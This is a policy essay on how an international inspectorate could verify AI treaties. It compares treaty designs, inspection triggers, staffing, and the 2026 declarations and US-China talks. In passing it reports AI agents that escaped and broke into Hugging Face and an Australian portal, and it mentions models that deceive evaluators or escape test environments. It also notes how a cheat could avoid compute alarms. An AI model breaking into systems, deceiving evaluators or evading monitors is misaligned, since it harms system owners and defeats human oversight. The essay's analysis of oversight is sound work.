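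Once the agency calls an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. Under Article III, the council must also spend up to 24 hours seeking consensus on matters of substance before it votes. If that applies to inspections, about two days could pass between the council taking up a case and inspectors entering the site, compared with up to five days between warning and entry under the Chemical Weapons Convention. While inspectors wait to enter, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. This closes a gap in the chemical weapons rules, which don't allow inspectors to search people on foot, but the operator could still send the model weights abroad over the internet.

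Under the draft, both the inspected government and the one that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, using lists the agency maintains in advance. This reassures a host worried about spies, but it also lets a guilty government approve only people it expects to be lenient. The draft has no rule for who approves inspectors in place of the requesting government when the agency itself starts the case. It allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, a number the council can change by majority vote.

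The draft protects secrets unevenly. After a challenge inspection, the team may tell the council only what is relevant to the treaty. But routine monitoring could leave the agency holding training code and complete models from developers in rival countries, which would make it an attractive target for intelligence services. The draft requires "robust security practices" and a log of who views the data. If the agency held only fingerprints of the models and left the files with their owners, a breach would expose much less.

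Two provisions draw on lessons from older treaties. Members would have to protect whistleblowers, cancel any confidentiality contract that stopped them from reporting violations, and offer them and their families asylum. Defectors did much to expose the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes, so these protections could prove as valuable as the inspections. Members would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means, or hide activities from them. In the Uppsala dataset, all ten clauses against interference and all seven against concealment are in two-party treaties, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, so a worldwide treaty containing them would be new.

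### A council that starts with two members

A report from the same institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would put fewer governments in charge. It proposes an executive council that starts with only the United States and China and can add others later. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two countries, and that a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology develops.

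A majority on a two-member council requires both votes. Unless special voting rules applied, each country could block an inspection of itself, and the council could deadlock as the joint US-Soviet commissions sometimes did. The report partly makes up for this by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering. That might satisfy the United States and China, which could each leave if they suspected cheating, but it would give other governments little reason to trust the result.

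Scher and colleagues use the same limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can download these models, but the agreement would prohibit training another on that scale. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information. They also say the political will does not yet exist. They argue that the plan is still justified because even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

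Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller will probably reject the limits but could still want an inspectorate. Inspectors could check compliance with a higher limit or with a rule that developers must keep dangerous models under control. A higher limit would also be easier to verify because the forbidden runs would need more chips or more time.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests building up to inspections gradually. National AI safety institutes would first test advanced models together, then agree on safeguards at international summits and monitor whether countries applied them. Trial inspections of data centres would come last. Belfield also suggests that only countries with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to accept inspectors.

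This incentive could work well with countries that depend on imported chips. It is weaker with China, which makes its own, and it would give the United States no new reason to accept inspectors, since American companies design most of these chips. The order of the steps would give governments experience of working together, but it would leave the hardest question, whether foreigners may enter a data centre, unresolved until the end.

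### Letting an alarm start an inspection

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would give continuous monitoring priority over inspections. A worldwide network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing patterns, along with measurements that operators volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities, and would also carry out inspections when a member requested one or the data showed something unusual. The proposal models the organisation on the OPCW and the monitoring on the test ban treaty's sensor network, and advises against giving the work to the IAEA.

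Its most unusual feature is that an anomaly in computing activity could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without a government having to accuse anyone. The stated reason is that states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron, so verification cannot depend on their willingness to accuse.

Powerful patrons are probably one of several things that deter members of the Chemical Weapons Convention from requesting challenge inspections, along with fear of retaliation and of finding nothing. No member requested one in Syria, which Russia protected, but no member has requested one anywhere else either, including in countries without a powerful patron. Russia also could not have blocked an inspection on its own. An automatic trigger would help with all three deterrents, since no member would have to make an accusation.

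An international AI inspectorate would not ensure that states admit its inspectors. Iran kept the IAEA out of its bombed sites even after the agency and its board had both asked for access. In AI, the states most likely to be suspected of violations include the great powers, which can refuse inspection without another state's protection.

The table compares the two most specific designs with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

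| | Draft superintelligence treaty | Uppsala design | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger a challenge inspection | Any member, or the agency's analysts through the council | Any member, or an automatic alarm | Any member |
| Who can stop it | The council, unless eight of 15 members approve | Nobody named | 31 of 41 council members, within 12 hours |
| Notice before entry | Up to 24 hours | Not specified | Up to five days at undeclared sites |
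| Staff | Agency officials whom both sides approve | Permanent staff of a new organisation | Full-time inspectors, none from the accusing or accused country |
| Protection of secrets | Inspectors report only what is relevant to the treaty | Not specified | Managed access |

False alarms are the main risk of the automatic trigger. Suppose the network checks 500 data centres every week and wrongly flags 1% of those that are complying. It would produce 260 false alarms a year. If one site broke the treaty that year and the network detected it, only 1 of the 261 alarms would be real. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would leave 26 false alarms, still more than the 20 inspections a year that the draft superintelligence treaty allows in any one country.

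These rates are invented, because nobody has published real ones, but the problem is hard to avoid when violations are rare and checks are frequent. Innocent operators would soon tire of the visits, and governments would come to expect inspectors to find nothing, which would make a real alarm easier to dismiss. A careful cheat could also avoid setting off an alarm by keeping its power use steady, and an undeclared data centre might not be in the data.

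Someone would also have to set the alarm's sensitivity, and a small change could determine which countries are inspected. Governments would fight over that setting much as they now fight over votes. Under the test ban treaty, only member states can request an inspection.

A graded response would keep most of the benefit. An alarm could automatically require the operator to explain what happened and release the relevant logs within a day or two. Analysts would then close most cases without a visit. If the explanation was inadequate or the logs were missing, inspectors would visit the site unless a large majority of the council voted to stop them. No government would have to make an accusation, and the inspectorate would not have to send a team every time a site's electricity bill was unusual.

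### Finding inspectors the industry would rather hire

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors come from fields with fewer well-paid private jobs, so the IAEA and OPCW have not faced this much competition for staff.

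Many inspection tasks do not need a top AI engineer. Electricians can read power meters, auditors can compare chip deliveries with serial numbers, and experienced investigators can interview staff. An inspectorate with 20 specialists at $1 million each and 80 other inspectors at $105,000 would spend about $28 million a year on salaries. Paying all 100 inspectors $1 million would cost $100 million, roughly the OPCW's entire annual budget. The hard part might be getting governments to accept a pay scale on which some inspectors earned far more than the director-general.

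Governments could lend experts instead, as they did to UNSCOM in Iraq. This would be quick, and the lending governments would pay. But it would recreate UNSCOM's problem of divided loyalties, which would be more serious in AI because the same knowledge has both commercial and military value.

A roster would be cheaper than a full-time corps, but many of the best AI engineers work for a handful of companies, and few developers would let a competitor's employee inspect them. The roster would have to draw mainly on retired engineers and staff from universities, nonprofits and national AI safety institutes, fewer of whom have recent experience with the largest training runs.

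Inspectors' recent experience matters because AI changes so quickly. The Uppsala proposal puts the cycle of AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, and it attributes a loss of expertise at the OPCW to its seven-year limit on service. But an AI inspector who had been away from development for seven years might not recognise new ways of disguising a run. A small permanent core with specialists on contracts of two or three years seems the best compromise, provided the specialists then stay away for a while from the companies they inspected.

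The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on the inspectorate's design. If a country received the full 20 challenge inspections a year, and each took eight people two weeks, the work would total 320 person-weeks, or about seven full-time inspectors. Resident monitoring would need far more, because staffing one post day and night takes about five people. With one post each, 200 facilities would need 1,000 people, ten times the OPCW's inspection staff. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing physical access at first, and to rely more on tamper-resistant devices in the chips once these exist. A small inspectorate could therefore realistically investigate suspicions, but it could not watch every large data centre without such devices.

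### What governments signed in the autumn

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) listed 22 endorsers, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on its list. Counts can differ because the statement stayed open to new endorsers.

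The call asks developers to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks of their models. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when an AI system crosses an agreed threshold. The call is not binding. Its endorsers have agreed only to explore verification, leaving the thresholds, the inspectors and their powers for later negotiation.

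There is a good case for starting so modestly. Most countries have no advanced AI company, but an agent that escapes from one can still break into their computers, as happened in Australia. These countries cannot compel an American or Chinese developer to open its records. Endorsing a common institution early at least gives them a say in its design before the United States and China settle it between themselves.

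The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) is more detailed and has a different list of signatories. It names the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

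The signatories mention verification once, in a list of areas where they see an urgent need for "tangible and immediate results". Developers specifically promise to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing arrangements, so each company can keep setting its own terms. They also promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. The signatories will share information on serious incidents and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

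The declaration could still help a future inspectorate. Governments promised whistleblowers secure channels and protection from retaliation, and the signatories agreed to publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format. If developers and governments keep these promises, inspectors will have better records and more witnesses. But a company could turn an evaluator away by saying that access was not appropriate in that case, and no outside body could overrule it.

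António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had welcomed the September call. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that on 23 November, in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks. He argued that people can keep control of the technology only with international oversight. His appeal is not binding, and a year is very short by the standards of arms control, where negotiators spent six years on the failed biological weapons protocol. It would be enough for a statement of principles, or possibly for a small body with a narrow task.

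### Why Washington and Beijing hold back

President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, the term he prefers for AI in general, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The best argument for this position is that the United States leads in AI, so inspectors would find more worth stealing there than anywhere else, and an international staff would include people from competing countries. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, as The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports. China called the accusation groundless. A government that believes the accusation will not want inspections to give foreigners another way to obtain American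 technology.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, adds that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American developers to stay ahead. If he is right, an inspectorate that slowed honest countries and missed a secret programme would leave the United States worse off. This is a serious objection to strict limits with weak verification. It is less persuasive against checks on whether developers control their agents, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal were American.

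Trump opposes a worldwide regulator but may accept an arrangement between two governments. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi Jinping, China's president, had agreed to set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or how they would apply.

China speaks more warmly of global governance, but neither of the two statements below commits it to admitting inspectors. On 16 November, asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticised closed and exclusive groups, according to China News Service. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that three days later Xi told Trump that their countries should work together against AI safety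 risks and keep AI under human control.

Chinese regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms behind services offered to the public, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Official guidance also warns of models that deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. But Chinese rules don't give independent evaluators continuing access while a company develops a model. An international inspectorate would have to work with a state that considers such checks its own job.

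China also has strategic reasons to be reluctant. Inspectors would learn how many advanced chips it has and how well it uses them, while the United States is restricting its supply. A limit on training could also keep China in second place. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that Beijing may see such proposals as a covert way to contain it. Kimmel compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity before it will negotiate.

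Researchers from both countries have tried to find common ground in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They start with how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. An inspector could check a claim that a data centre trained no model above a stated size, but "keep AI safe" is too vague to inspect. They discuss three complementary approaches, based respectively on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and call for research that both countries can trust. They acknowledge that some of the methods are less mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more testing. The paper does not bind either government, but technical experts who have worked on a problem together could later help negotiators, as the chemical industry's trial inspections did.

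### The incident channel

The United States and China opened a new series of AI talks in September, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, about two years after their previous official dialogue on AI safety. At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold another exchange by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

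In mid-November it was still unclear what would count as an incident. Bessent had proposed covering incidents that could threaten national security, a phrase that could be read very broadly or very narrowly. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

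Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, the US government could learn from the Chinese government that an American agent had broken into a system.

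Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account with links to China's state broadcaster, called in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* for the November talks to set agreed levels of risk, deadlines for notification, a list of what to share, and consequences for failing to report. These terms would begin to create a duty that someone could verify. Bessent's public aims were less demanding. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing models before release.

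Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the formal dialogue did not take place there. UDN reported on 21 November that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November the Chinese business publication Caixin still described it as upcoming.

The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA did not find the agreement in any of the written statements. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. Inspectors would struggle to monitor it because a log can record that an officer pressed a button but not whether the officer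 had time to think, and because armies guard their command systems closely.

Earlier agreements between the United States and China give reasons for caution. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to use a hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

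The AI channel has a similar weakness. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have only Washington's word that it was an accident. A few technical experts whom both sides had approved in advance could examine the developer's logs and report on a single question, such as whether anyone had instructed the agent to attack. That would expose far fewer secrets than inspecting the developer's training runs. But both governments would have to want an answer, and one of them might prefer not to give it.

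A full treaty looks a long way off. Chan told AFP that arms control for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited exchanges on new threats and on ways to detect dangerous capabilities, through the official dialogue and less formal meetings of experts. These exchanges would build familiarity without requiring anyone to open a data centre to inspectors.

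If negotiators attempt a treaty, they may leave out whatever is hardest to inspect. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the 1963 test ban treaty excluded underground nuclear tests, the kind that needed intrusive verification. Underground testing then continued for decades. The article suggests starting with computing resources, because data centres and their power supplies are easy to see and an agreement could require their logs. An AI treaty with a similar gap could cover the largest known data centres but exclude smaller or military ones, which would give developers who wanted to avoid inspectors an obvious place to move their work.
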